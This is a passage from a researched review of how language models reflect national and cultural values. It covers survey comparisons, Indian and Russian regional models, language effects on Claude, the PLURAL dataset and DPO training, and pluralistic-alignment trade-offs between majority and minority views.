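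Newer models may need less help from survey data. Liu and colleagues compared a prompt to role-play a member of a country with the same prompt plus five examples of how people in that country answered other questions. On their scale, where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4 scored 0.815 for China by default, 0.825 with role-play and 0.863 with the examples. GPT-5's corresponding scores were 0.835, 0.895 and 0.900. For Germany, the examples slightly lowered GPT-5's score. Five examples apparently gave GPT-5 little information it lacked, though China and Germany are among the most written-about countries in the world. Its training data may also have included published WVS results, which would help on these questions but not necessarily on new ones.

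Studies of factual knowledge about cultures support the same conclusion. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), models answered more questions correctly when an English prompt named the culture than when the question was in the local language without that context. Naming the culture also made the answers more uniform and more stereotypical. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which covers about 80 models, concludes that poor results in a local language often come from weak command of the language rather than missing cultural knowledge. However, a model can learn a fact, such as the name of a national dish, from a single page. Values are harder to learn because no single person's writing reveals how many people hold a view, such as distrust of the courts.

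There is weaker evidence that models capture how people within a country differ. Ziaei followed one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through its training. Before instruction training, its predictions varied about 1.2 times as much as people's real answers, in both Western and non-Western countries. After the first stage of instruction training, the ratio was 0.81 for Western countries and 0.43 for the others. This could mean that the model had learned how much, say, Nigerians differ from one another, and that instruction training suppressed this variety. But the original model's predictions varied too much in both groups of countries and were less accurate than always choosing the most common answer, so much of their variety may have been random.

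Attempts to bring the variety back had limited success. Raising the temperature to 1 changed only 3.7 percent of predictions from the model Ziaei had fine-tuned on survey answers. Replacing a random 5 percent of its predictions with those of a smaller model raised Nigeria's ratio from 0.13 to 0.36, but random errors would raise it too. Asking for percentages worked better in one case. GPT-4o had predicted "never" for everyone on the question about wife-beating, but its answers varied again when Ziaei asked it for a percentage for each answer and drew from those. Accuracy fell by 12 points, partly because drawing answers at random usually lowers it.

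More reasoning doesn't seem to reveal much hidden knowledge either. When Wang and colleagues let two Qwen3 models reason before answering as survey respondents, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may gain more.

The success of value personas suggests that some of the information is missing. The models became more accurate when given Ghanaians' actual values, so they either lacked information about how common those values were or couldn't use it when given only the country's name. They could infer other opinions from the values, which is encouraging for countries with good surveys. For countries without them, such as North Korea, a country prompt may be the only option, and nobody can check whether it moves the model's answers closer to people's actual opinions, as it did for Jordan, or further away, as it did for Taiwan.

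## What regional models change

A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned. A regional model, built or adapted for the language and users of one country or region, might supply what other models lack, because its developers choose the training text and the annotators. Governments also have political reasons to fund such models, which they often call "sovereign". *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) explains that governments increasingly see a strategic risk in relying on models whose default norms are foreign.

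### How developers build a regional model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text from a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing. A regional developer can pretrain a model from scratch or, for far less money, continue training a foreign one on local text. The developer then fine-tunes the model on instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers, and often on preference data.

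Local people's values could enter at any of these stages. Pretraining text contains the opinions of whoever writes in the language. Instruction data reflects the values of the people who wrote the answers, so an American's advice about marriage still reflects that American's values after machine translation into Hindi. Preference data reflects the annotators' values if the answers they choose between really differ. Survey answers are another source, which Jiang and colleagues used for their single-continent models.

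Local material tends to become scarcer in the later stages of training. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites research that calls this a "cultural data funnel", in which explicit cultural content declines sharply during fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning training.

Nanda, a Hindi model with 10 billion parameters, shows how this happens. Its developers started from Meta's Llama 3 and wanted to "usher in a culturally-aware AI era". But *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reports that they machine-translated English instruction datasets into Hindi, as did the developers of two other Hindi models, Airavata and Gajendra. These projects used little native Hindi material, such as a set of about 6,000 how-to articles. The paper also notes that developers present Jais, a model for Arabic speakers, as a way to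 preserve Arabic culture, but that evaluations of regional models mostly measure language skills.

### Six Indian models

*Fluent but Foreign*, from the team that later made PLURAL, tested whether regional models share the values of the people they are meant for. It compared six Indian models with six global ones, including GPT-4o. Five of the Indian models were built on models from Meta, Google or the French company Mistral. Only Krutrim-2 seems to have been built without a foreign model.

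The researchers first asked twelve models each of the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map 100 times. None landed in India's quarter of the map, which combines traditional and survival values. With the plain English questions, the average American's answers were closer to India's on the map than any Indian model's were. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20 percent closer to India, but the Indian models only 6 percent. The researchers suspect that regional training had made the Indian models more rigid.

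A second test used 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indians and Americans differ. It measured each model's tilt as

tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity between India and US),

where −1 means fully American and 1 fully Indian. No model leaned toward India by a statistically significant amount. Sarvam-M, the strongest Indian model, had a tilt of −0.22, further toward the United States than the Mistral model it came from. Asking in Hindi changed the Indian models' tilt by only 0.06 on average.

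Part of this tilt may come from how much people in each country agree with one another. On whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 63 percent of Americans said "very bad", while the Indians' most common answer, "very good", got only 30 percent. Before the division, a model that always gave the Americans' most common answer to this question would tilt toward the United States by 0.34, while one that always gave the Indians' would tilt toward India by only 0.23. Since models often put nearly all the probability on one answer, the measure favors the population that agrees more. This doesn't explain Sarvam-M's answers to the question, though, since Sarvam-M chose "very bad" 98 percent of the time and only 17 percent of Indians did.

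The most informative comparison is between each Indian model and its foreign base model, because both answered the same questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about customs in each country.

| Base model | Indian model | India: base | India: adapted | US: base | US: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Gajendra | 57 | 45 | 69 | 59 |
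| Llama-2-7B | Airavata | 57 | 52 | 69 | 70 |
| Gemma-7B | Aryabhatta | 50 | 53 | 82 | 74 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | Sarvam-M | 81 | 79 | 92 | 87 |

Three of the four models scored lower on questions about India after regional training than before it. The small changes are weak evidence, because there were only 46 questions on India and the researchers' significance tests seem to count all 120 repetitions of each question as separate observations. The higher scores on American customs may only mean that those 20 questions were easier. But Sarvam-M's score on a test of Indian etiquette also fell from 61 to 35 percent, when random guessing would get 33. For instance, it wrongly classed passing the salt with only the left hand as acceptable in India, a question its base model had answered correctly.

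To see whether this affects ordinary use, the researchers asked 115 Indians to write short essays on subjects such as their favorite food and festival. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to those written alone than essays written with GPT-4o were (0.575 against 0.559, where 1 means identical). When people wrote about foods and public figures, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day as a favorite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue.

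Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data, arguing that a small number of translated or local examples can't offset pretraining text that comes overwhelmingly from Western internet users. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models on different data. Krutrim-2 complicates the explanation somewhat, because it leaned toward American opinion even though it wasn't built on a foreign model. However, its developers may have pretrained it on much the same web text as other models.

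The study covers one country and mostly small models, from 7 to 24 billion parameters. It also offers little evidence about the effect of local annotators, because the weakness it identifies lies in pretraining and in translated instruction data. A developer who paid thousands of Indians to judge answers that really differ might get another result.

### Does skill in a language bring agreement with its speakers?

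If models learned a population's values along with its language, they would match those values better as they improved in the language. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Without naming a country, they asked each model in one of these languages to imagine a survey of several people on some topic and write down the replies. A second model labeled each reply as for or against. They then compared the share in favor on each topic with the real share in the joint data of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

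Among Google's Gemma models (2 to 27 billion parameters), those with better scores on language tests also matched survey respondents more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the relationship was negative or insignificant outside English. A model's skill in Danish is therefore poor evidence that it answers as Danes would. The study has too few models in each family to explain why the two families differ, and it doesn't cover the languages furthest from English.

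A model's consistency predicted its agreement with a population better than its language skill did, partly because inconsistent answers lower the measured correlation. Suppose a model's underlying views correlate 0.9 with those of a population. If two rounds of its answers correlate only 0.25, its measured correlation with the population will be about 0.45 (0.9 × √0.25). If a newer version has the same underlying views but its rounds correlate 0.64, the measured figure rises to 0.72. A regional model could therefore appear to gain local values when it has only become more consistent.

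### The case of GigaChat and YandexGPT

Russia has two widely used domestic models, GigaChat from Sberbank and YandexGPT from Yandex. In August 2026, Gertsen's *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* reported that Russian scientists had studied the "cultural code" of AI and found that these two models reproduce the Russian context more accurately than others. According to the article, this is because models absorb the values of the people who train them, especially during preference training, which for these two takes place inside Russia.

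The reported findings closely resemble those of a study from the Moscow business school SKOLKOVO and may come from the same line of work. *Культурный код искусственного интеллекта* ("The Cultural Code of Artificial Intelligence"), by Didenko, Balakir and colleagues (2025), used six cultural dimensions from the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The researchers gave models 2,953 everyday situations with two possible responses each. Compared with the average American or Chinese model, the Russian models favored competition less, accepted unequal power less and thought further ahead. The researchers say this profile partly resembles Scandinavia's.

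That is an odd result for models that supposedly reproduce Russian culture. Models in general were also far more oriented to the long term than the people in Hofstede's surveys. The evidence for something distinctively Russian is that GigaChat and YandexGPT answered like individualists in some situations and like collectivists in others, so their scores had two peaks. The researchers connect this with the economist Alexander Auzan's theory that there are two Russias, one individualist and one collectivist. But the theory is about differences between people, so a model whose answers change with the situation isn't evidence for it. A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question would also produce two peaks, because its score on each question would be close to 0 or 1.

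The SKOLKOVO team believes that values enter a model when annotators choose between answers. None of its three experiments varied the annotators, so this remains a hypothesis.

Other evidence is more favorable to the Russian models. In *Language-dependent Moral Basis of Large Language Models in a Trolley Dilemma*, Baltsat, Kapitonov and Popov asked models whom to save in an unavoidable accident. YandexGPT's answers in Russian correlated with human answers at 0.67, compared with 0.18 for Microsoft's small Phi-3.1 in English. But the two cases differ in both model and language, so the comparison can't show that Russian training made the difference. The models also often saved people of higher status, while humans tended to save the young.

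www1.ru's *AI must understand jokes, hints, and the cultural code of Russia* (2026) describes a survey by the polling organization NAFI in which 71 percent of Russian respondents named Yandex's domestic assistant, Alisa AI, among the services that best understand the Russian context. Familiarity with Alisa AI probably raised that figure, but users can notice things that questionnaires miss, such as whether a model understands a joke.

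PLURAL gives the clearest sign that training can move a model toward one country's values. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries, using comparisons generated from that country's survey answers. The trained copies' errors, measured against national scores from a separate study of managers, were up to 27.7 percent smaller than those of the alternatives. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also found the copies' answers more typical of local values, although they saw only the prompts on which the models differed most. All the training data was in English, so the Indian copy moved toward Indian values without any Hindi text. Training on Hindi text that lacked information about those values had done little.

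### How one model changes with the language

A global model already behaves differently across languages, even if nobody planned it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* examined 309,815 conversations in the 20 languages people use most with Claude. A Claude model marked which of 339 values each response expressed. The researchers reduced these values to four scales, such as warmth versus rigor, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

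Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. It deferred to users most in Arabic and was most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. The company hasn't established what causes the variation or how much of it is desirable.

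The news site The Decoder points out that the four scales capture only about 15 percent of the variation that remained after the adjustments, and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out that the labeling model treats languages differently. For instance, it may count polite stock phrases in Arabic as warmth. The study also didn't compare Claude with surveys of Arabic or Hindi speakers. A warmer tone in Hindi doesn't mean that Claude's advice on marriage or religion is any closer to what Hindi speakers think.

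Language can matter more than the choice of model. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from five countries write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. Each model wrote supporting, opposing and neutral passages on each topic, and the researchers measured where the neutral ones fell between the other two. Of the systematic variation in this position, 62 percent involved the language and 12 percent the model. The models also shifted in similar ways across languages, with those from a developer in Seoul and one in California showing much the same pattern.

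Choosing a different model can still change the values that users encounter. Didenko and Shabanova's team ran its *GYROval* test on twenty models and repeated it in Russian for eleven. Changing conditions such as the role or the language sometimes moved scores by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. A model that is more traditional than others in English will therefore probably be more traditional in Russian too.

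When a model's answers change with the language of the prompt, the change may not reflect a difference between cultures. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* does find that the prompt's language moves models between independent and interdependent views of social life, a distinction from cultural psychology. But Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether the pattern they found across languages matched known differences in cultural values, and found no link beyond chance. All their models received the same translated phrases, so the wording of the translations could have caused the pattern.

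Differences in phrasing among prompts on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model, accounted for 88 percent of all variation in the study's data. Language accounted for about 7.4 percent. If an auditor compares one Hindi prompt with one English prompt, only about 8 percent of the expected squared difference is due to language (7.4 out of 95.4). With ten phrasings in each language, the share rises to about 46 percent, because averaging cancels much of the variation from phrasing.

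Names and local details can mislead an auditor in a similar way. When Agarwal and colleagues told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user, all its first suggestions named Indian foods, festivals or people. The descriptions around them were as generic as before, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". The model would still have scored perfectly on a test that counts mentions of Diwali. Auditors could guard against this with two separate tests, one that changes only the names in a request and one that changes only the facts that should affect the advice.

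### Local control and its risks

Local control remains a good argument for regional models. An Indian company can recruit Tamil-speaking annotators who use only a phone, whom PRISM could not reach. It can also decide what counts as a good answer about caring for parents, and it doesn't depend on a foreign company's next update. But if the company starts from a foreign base model, controlling the last stages of training doesn't remove what that model learned in the first stages.

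A successful regional model could still replace one national majority's values with another's. Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra were adapted to only one Indian language, Hindi. The World Values Survey's latest Indian interviews were also only in Hindi, so a model that matched them perfectly would match Hindi speakers, and testing it against the same data would not reveal who is missing. Standard preference training on a pool of Indian annotators would then amplify the majority's answers, as it does with American annotators.

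A government may also want a model to express official values, whether or not most citizens hold them. Russian laboratories will be able to test models for "spirituality and morality", according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). The test is voluntary, but passing it can lead to state support, including government contracts. Yandex, whose own models may take the test, has given the government its own proposal for the questions, according to APN's *Яндекс представил бенчмарк для проверки ИИ на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), which cites the newspaper Kommersant.

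Official viewpoints seem to have shaped some national models much more than others. In an informal check reported in *iva's shortform*, iva put 21 politically sensitive questions to GigaChat 3 and a similar set about China to Alibaba's Qwen3. In Russian, GigaChat gave three answers slanted toward the Russian government's position, and in English it gave none. Qwen gave 19 answers slanted toward the Chinese Communist Party in each language. The gap is wide, but the exact numbers deserve little weight because Claude wrote the questions and analyzed the answers.

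Independent surveys can show where official values differ from popular ones. In GlobalOpinionQA, only about 31 percent of Russian respondents called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. A Russian model that presented this disapproval as the national view might well pass a test of traditional values, but it would misrepresent most of the people it was built for.

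## Pluralistic alignment and training on respondents from many countries

A model that repeated the majority's view to every user in a country would still be wrong about everyone who disagrees. Pluralistic alignment is the effort to avoid this by designing AI systems that serve people with differing values instead of a single averaged set of values. The term covers several aims, and survey data good enough for one may be useless for another.

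### Three forms of pluralism and the data they need

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralistic alignment. An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model answers from the viewpoint the user or developer specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

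Suppose a user asks whether grown children should take in parents who can no longer live alone, and 70 percent of people in the user's country would say yes. An Overton model would present the case for both answers in one reply. A steerable model told to answer as a devout villager might argue that children owe this to their parents. A distributional model would answer yes about 70 percent of the time and no the rest. Researchers want this behavior when they try out a survey on simulated people, though it would be strange in an adviser.

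Now suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of the country's population. Ten percent of the minority say yes, compared with 85 percent of everyone else, so the national figure is 70 percent. The table shows what happens if the survey never reached the minority and the model assumes that they answer like everyone else.

| Form | Respondent data needed | Result if the minority is missing |
|---|---|---|
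| Overton | Some people from every group with a distinct view, and their reasons | The reply covers "no", but only with the majority's reasons for it |
| Steerable | Enough people from each group to learn its answers, with the group recorded | The model expects 85% of the minority to say yes, when 10% do |
| Distributional | A sample in which each group has its real share | The model answers yes 85% of the time, when 70% of people do |

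The steerable model is off by 75 points, but the distributional model is off by only 15 because the minority is a small part of the country. A test against national percentages would therefore miss most of the harm to the minority.

Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, even though it looks the least demanding. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers and setting a minimum level of support. If a fifth of the minority, and nobody else, thinks the whole village should provide the care, that view has 4 percent support nationally. A threshold of 5 percent would exclude it even with a perfect sample. Without a threshold, the model may give fringe claims the same space as common ones, a problem known as false balance. Sorensen and colleagues propose that the model state how much support each answer has, which requires the same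 representative sample as a distributional model.

Steering a model by a broad label such as "Indian" can hide differences among the people the label describes. A distributional model produces harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Its developer also has to choose a population to match, and there is no obvious choice for an assistant that people use worldwide.

Sorensen and colleagues also found that standard instruction and preference training makes models match the distribution of human answers less closely. They compared several models with survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA before and after this training, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions. For Google's Gemma-7B, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan, from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States and from 0.35 to 0.51 for Germany. Real Japanese and American answers are 0.26 apart, so the finished model was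 about twice as far from either country as they are from each other. The distance grew by nearly the same amount for all three countries, which suggests that training made the answers less varied rather than more American.

Developers have since tried to train models for particular forms of pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to teach a single small model to present several views. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed separate models for different communities and another model to merge their answers. Work on national differences mostly aims at steering, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both cultural alignment and personalization as steering.

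### How PLURAL turns a survey into training data

Agarwal and colleagues made the PLURAL dataset from the Integrated Values Survey, and it supplies much more data for steering models than earlier projects did. In one of its generated comparisons, a Zimbabwean mother of two who is her family's only breadwinner asks what she should do if her country called on her to fight in a war, and the two responses give opposing advice.

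Deciding which questions were prescriptive was partly a matter of judgment, and another team might have decided differently. Two researchers independently sorted the 59 groups of questions and agreed on 79.7 percent of them. The team kept the 35 groups that either researcher had called prescriptive, then added six more after a second look.

The researchers matched each country's 100 respondents to the national mix of sex, age and education. In simulations, samples of that size nearly always came close to the real mix, though their results on opinions may still be off by several points. The researchers didn't match the samples by religion, ethnicity or region, so a minority that makes up 3 percent of a country would have about three respondents.

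For every respondent and question group, the team had one of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 or DeepSeek-V3.2) write five scenarios in English. Using several models reduces the influence of any one model's habits. (Five scenarios for each of 41 groups and 2,000 people would make 410,000 comparisons, somewhat fewer than the roughly 500,000 that Agarwal and colleagues report.)

The researchers read 50 random comparisons and judged 98 percent of them faithful to the survey answers. Slips included Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Among pairs of scenarios written for people with similar backgrounds and values, only 3.3 percent were very similar.

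More importantly, the researchers checked whether respondents from the same country still differed from one another. They converted each comparison into numbers that represent its meaning and averaged the difference between preferred and rejected responses for each respondent. They then measured how far apart respondents from the same country were, both in this data and in the original survey. The two sets of distances had almost the same spread, with a mismatch of about 5 percent of the average distance. The generated data preserved differences between countries less completely. A classifier could identify a respondent's country from it 78 percent of the time, compared with 89.4 percent from the original answers.

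The check shows that the generated data is about as varied as the survey, but not that the same respondents differ in the same ways. If the models had swapped two respondents' values, the spread would be unchanged. Random differences between scenarios also increase the spread, because each respondent's average came from only about 50 comparisons. A stricter test would measure whether pairs of respondents who are far apart in the survey are also far apart in PLURAL.

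### What the country-specific models learned

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one each for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies against GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies that scores each society on nine cultural dimensions. Each copy responded to 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini rated the responses from 1 to 7, and the error was the average difference between a copy's scores and its country's GLOBE scores.

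Training reduced the error in all five countries, from 15.7 percent for Japan to 27.7 percent for India. The 27.7 percent is the improvement over the untrained model, although the paper's abstract presents it as an improvement over "strong baselines". The table shows how the Indian result depends on the training data.

| Training data for India | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| About 5,000 comparisons from invented Indian personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
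| 5,000 comparisons from PLURAL | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All Indian comparisons in PLURAL | 0.943 | −27.7% |

The second and third rows are the best evidence for using real respondents. The same models wrote both sets of comparisons by the same method, but one set started from survey answers and the other from made-up characters. The survey-based set reduced the error more than twice as much as the other set. What the models had already learned about Indians therefore can't explain the whole result.

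Prompting helped much less. Telling the untrained model the user's country reduced the error by 1.4 to 6.3 percent, and none of these gains was statistically significant. Giving it the country's actual GLOBE scores often didn't help at all, perhaps because such a small model can't turn a list of scores into advice. The researchers also trained copies of the model on the human choices in Community Alignment. This training brought a moderate gain for India and none for Brazil, although the data included about three times as many Indian comparisons as PLURAL and nearly twice as many Brazilian ones. PLURAL may have done better because its pairs differ in values by design, whereas people often choose responses for other reasons.

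The trained copies were very similar to one another. The five countries' real GLOBE profiles are 0.494 points apart on average, while the copies are 0.089 apart, or 18 percent as much. Training on only the preferred responses raised this figure to 30 percent after two passes through the data. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that PLURAL contains national differences that DPO partly erases.

The similarity also means that much of the improvement may depend little on which country's respondents a copy was trained on. Replacing one copy with another can't change the error against India's profile by more than the distance between the two copies. If the Indian copy is a typical distance from the rest, a copy trained on Brazilians or Japanese would have an error of at most 1.03 against India (0.943 + 0.089), compared with 1.304 for the untrained model. At least three quarters of the Indian copy's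 improvement would then come from changes that the other copies share. Cao and colleagues' test with random country names suggested a similar fraction. Scoring every copy against every country would show how much of the improvement is shared.

Results with other base models fit this reading. The team repeated the test for Brazil, which is further than India from the world average, so that a model gains less by becoming generically more typical of humanity. PLURAL still did better than the alternatives, but it reduced the error of two Qwen models by only 6.7 and 6.0 percent. (The researchers hadn't adjusted the training settings for those models.)

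The benchmark could show an error even for a copy that matched ordinary Zimbabweans perfectly, because middle managers are better educated than most people and work in organizations. GPT-5 Mini both wrote about a third of the training text and judged the results, although its ratings agreed closely with those of two stronger models.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recruited 176 human evaluators. Of these, 104 compared the trained copies with the untrained model, and 72 compared them with copies trained on Community Alignment. Each evaluator saw two responses to each of ten dilemmas. The table shows the estimated probability, in percent, that an evaluator found the PLURAL copy's response more typical of the country's values.

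| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72 | 58 | 71 | 66 |
| Community Alignment | 62 | 52 | not tested | 57 |

Neither Brazilian result was statistically significant, nor was the overall advantage over Community Alignment. The dilemmas were the 36 out of 900 on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the models compare on ordinary requests.

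The evaluators judged what is typical of their country, which may not be what they prefer. Agarwal and colleagues chose this question because their evaluators were not a representative sample. Of the 68 Indians, 53 were men and 52 were under 30, but a young man can know roughly what most Indians think without agreeing. However, this method can favor stereotypes, because clichés also look typical. One response suggested a WhatsApp group for planning a family reunion, and an evaluator called it "quintessentially Indian", though this local detail reveals little about values. The evaluators also said which response matched their own values, but the paper doesn't report those answers.

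### Fine-tuning for the people a model represents worst

A developer who does not want a separate model for each country might try to correct a general model only where it does badly. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested this in September 2026 with one question from the World Values Survey, "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answer is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States.

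One study described 63 kinds of people by country, sex, age and education, and asked three models to answer 100 times as each. The models were Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish Bielik-11B and the Chinese Qwen3-4B. Slovaks stood in for Poles, who were not in the World Values Survey (WVS) data. None of the models did best on its own country. Qwen did worst of all on the Chinese, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.436, because it answered 7 or 8 even when answering as Chinese people. Gemma and Bielik came closest to the Chinese, probably because the Chinese gave the most uniform answers of the three populations on this question, with 52 percent answering 1.

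The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the five groups it represented worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The training data contained each group's most common answers to about 200 questions on subjects other than religion, so it did not include the test question. The table shows how the errors changed.

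| Group | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen, trained on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik improved on all five of its target groups, but after training its five worst groups were all older Chinese people. Its error for Chinese people rose by 50 percent, but it started low, at 0.173, and the new error of about 0.25 only matched its earlier error for Slovaks. The average change across all groups outside the training targets was not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the increase for Chinese people.

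Czolgowski and Iyasele believe that Bielik learned how Americans answer surveys in general and applied this to religion. But its answers moved up the scale for everyone, which happened to help with Slovaks because they resemble Americans on this question. Qwen's answers for at least some older Chinese men also moved up, when training on Chinese data should have moved them down. Both models may simply have learned to give higher numbers. Training on shuffled answers in the same format would test this.

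The study covers one question, three countries and small models. Its clearest finding is that a correction meant for Americans also changed the answers for Chinese people, even though every prompt named the person's country.

### One global model or a model for each country

Developers who choose between one model and many decide both whose data each model learns from and whether it receives information about the user. The global model that Jiang and colleagues trained did at least as well on every continent as the models trained on one continent, but it also received many of each person's own answers. That result supports learning from many countries. It doesn't show that a single model can serve them all without information about the user.

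The main argument for separation is that conflicting examples interfere with each other. In *CuMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model with one shared set of weights learns an average that represents nobody, which they call mean collapse. If half of a population answers 1 and half answers 10, a single bell-shaped curve fits best when it is centered on 5.5. Their proof assumes that the model can produce only such a curve, but language models can put half of the probability on 1 and half on 10, and a model given a person's country can make a different prediction for each country. The proof also assumes that differences between groups are much larger than differences within them, which isn't true of most single survey questions. Interference may still happen in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that it does.

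Their solution, a compromise between one model and many, adds eight adapters to a shared model. A router picks two of them based on the question and a description of the person, such as a 55-year-old Buddhist in Thailand. On WorldValuesBench, with Qwen3-8B as the shared model, this method predicted 50.6 percent of answers correctly, compared with 45.5 percent after retraining all of the model's weights on the same data. Its Wasserstein distance from the human answers was also lower, at 0.188 against 0.223. When the router could not use the description, accuracy fell to 47.1 percent, so most of the advantage came from choosing adapters by who was answering.

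The system also lost little accuracy on kinds of people it hadn't trained on, dropping about 2 points on average over nine cultural regions, while a single ordinary adapter lost nearly 8. The router had grouped countries in a way that resembles the Inglehart–Welzel map, so it could treat a new person like culturally similar people. But Sun and colleagues describe this test as leaving out demographic profiles. If other people from the same countries stayed in the training data, the test is weak evidence of how the system would perform in countries that no survey reached. The comparison also lacks a majority baseline for each country.

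*CoCoA* (2026) compared separate adapters for ten language settings with one joint adapter, measuring how much the model favored things from other cultures. Where the context called for the local culture, the separate adapters lowered this bias by 21.2 points, and the joint adapter achieved 91 percent of that reduction. On neutral prompts, where the ideal score is 50, the separate adapters scored 50.3 and the joint one 56.2. About half of that excess also appeared in separate adapters that used the same default settings as the joint one, so pooling the data accounts for at most the other half. These results may not carry over to values, because choosing a local dish over a foreign one is easier than weighing a family's wishes against a career.

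The evidence so far favors sharing most of a model across countries while giving it information about the user. Small countries gain most from sharing, because patterns learned elsewhere can make up for a lack of local respondents. PLURAL would allow a better test, in which researchers train one model on all 20 countries, state the user's country in each request, and compare it with 20 separate copies, one for each country.

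### Should a model follow its country's majority?

Even if a model could reproduce each country's values perfectly, it would be unclear whether its advice to users should follow them. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately kept controversial values in PLURAL. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains responses that argue for that position.

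One argument for following national values is that a model that ignores a user's country isn't neutral, because it falls back on its default values, which in most models are closest to those of Western countries. Yao and colleagues add that a person's own preferences can't settle every question, because many situations depend on relationships and shared expectations. Someone who wants to turn down an elder's invitation needs to know how the elder will take it, whatever their own view of the custom.

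The strongest objection concerns people who disagree with the majority. If most people in a country think men should have priority when jobs are scarce, a model that follows them will give a woman worse career advice because of where she lives. This conflict may have appeared in PLURAL's training, where the copies improved on seven of GLOBE's nine dimensions but hardly changed on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may keep the models from giving less egalitarian answers. They leave open whether overriding that effect would represent people faithfully or reproduce a harmful bias.

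Even people who usually agree with the majority rarely do so on everything. If 70 percent of a country sides with the majority on each of five unrelated questions, only 17 percent side with it on all five (0.7 to the fifth power). With ten questions, only 3 percent do. Real opinions are related, so the true figures would be higher, but a model built from majority answers still describes an uncommon person. This is one way accurate national statistics can produce a stereotype. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a model risks stereotyping users if it defaults to the center of their country, but also risks erasing real cultural differences if it ignores national tendencies.

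Some researchers look for a rule that balances the two sides. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" of people whose benefits from each answer a developer combines into one score:

w = ((1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

Here u_i is the benefit to person i, n is the number of people, and α sets how heavily the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0, the score is the average benefit. At α = 1, the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean takes its place. As α grows, the score approaches the benefit to the worst-off person. Suppose the majority's preferred answer gives 80 percent of people a benefit of 1 and the rest a benefit of 0.1, while a compromise gives everyone 0.7.

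| α | Majority's answer | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Very large | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The formula selects the majority's answer at low values of α and the compromise at high ones, so it makes the disagreement precise but doesn't resolve it. It also assumes that one person's benefit can be compared with another's, which is hard to justify when people use rating scales differently. Some philosophers reject this approach entirely because they think values such as loyalty and freedom have no common measure.

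Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, suggest reporting "minority regret", which is how much less a minority values a model's answers than those of a model trained for that minority. For example, if its members value their preferred answer at 1, a compromise at 0.7 and the majority's answer at 0.1, their regret is 0.3 under the compromise and 0.9 under the majority's answer. To calculate this, a developer needs enough respondents from the minority to know what its members want.

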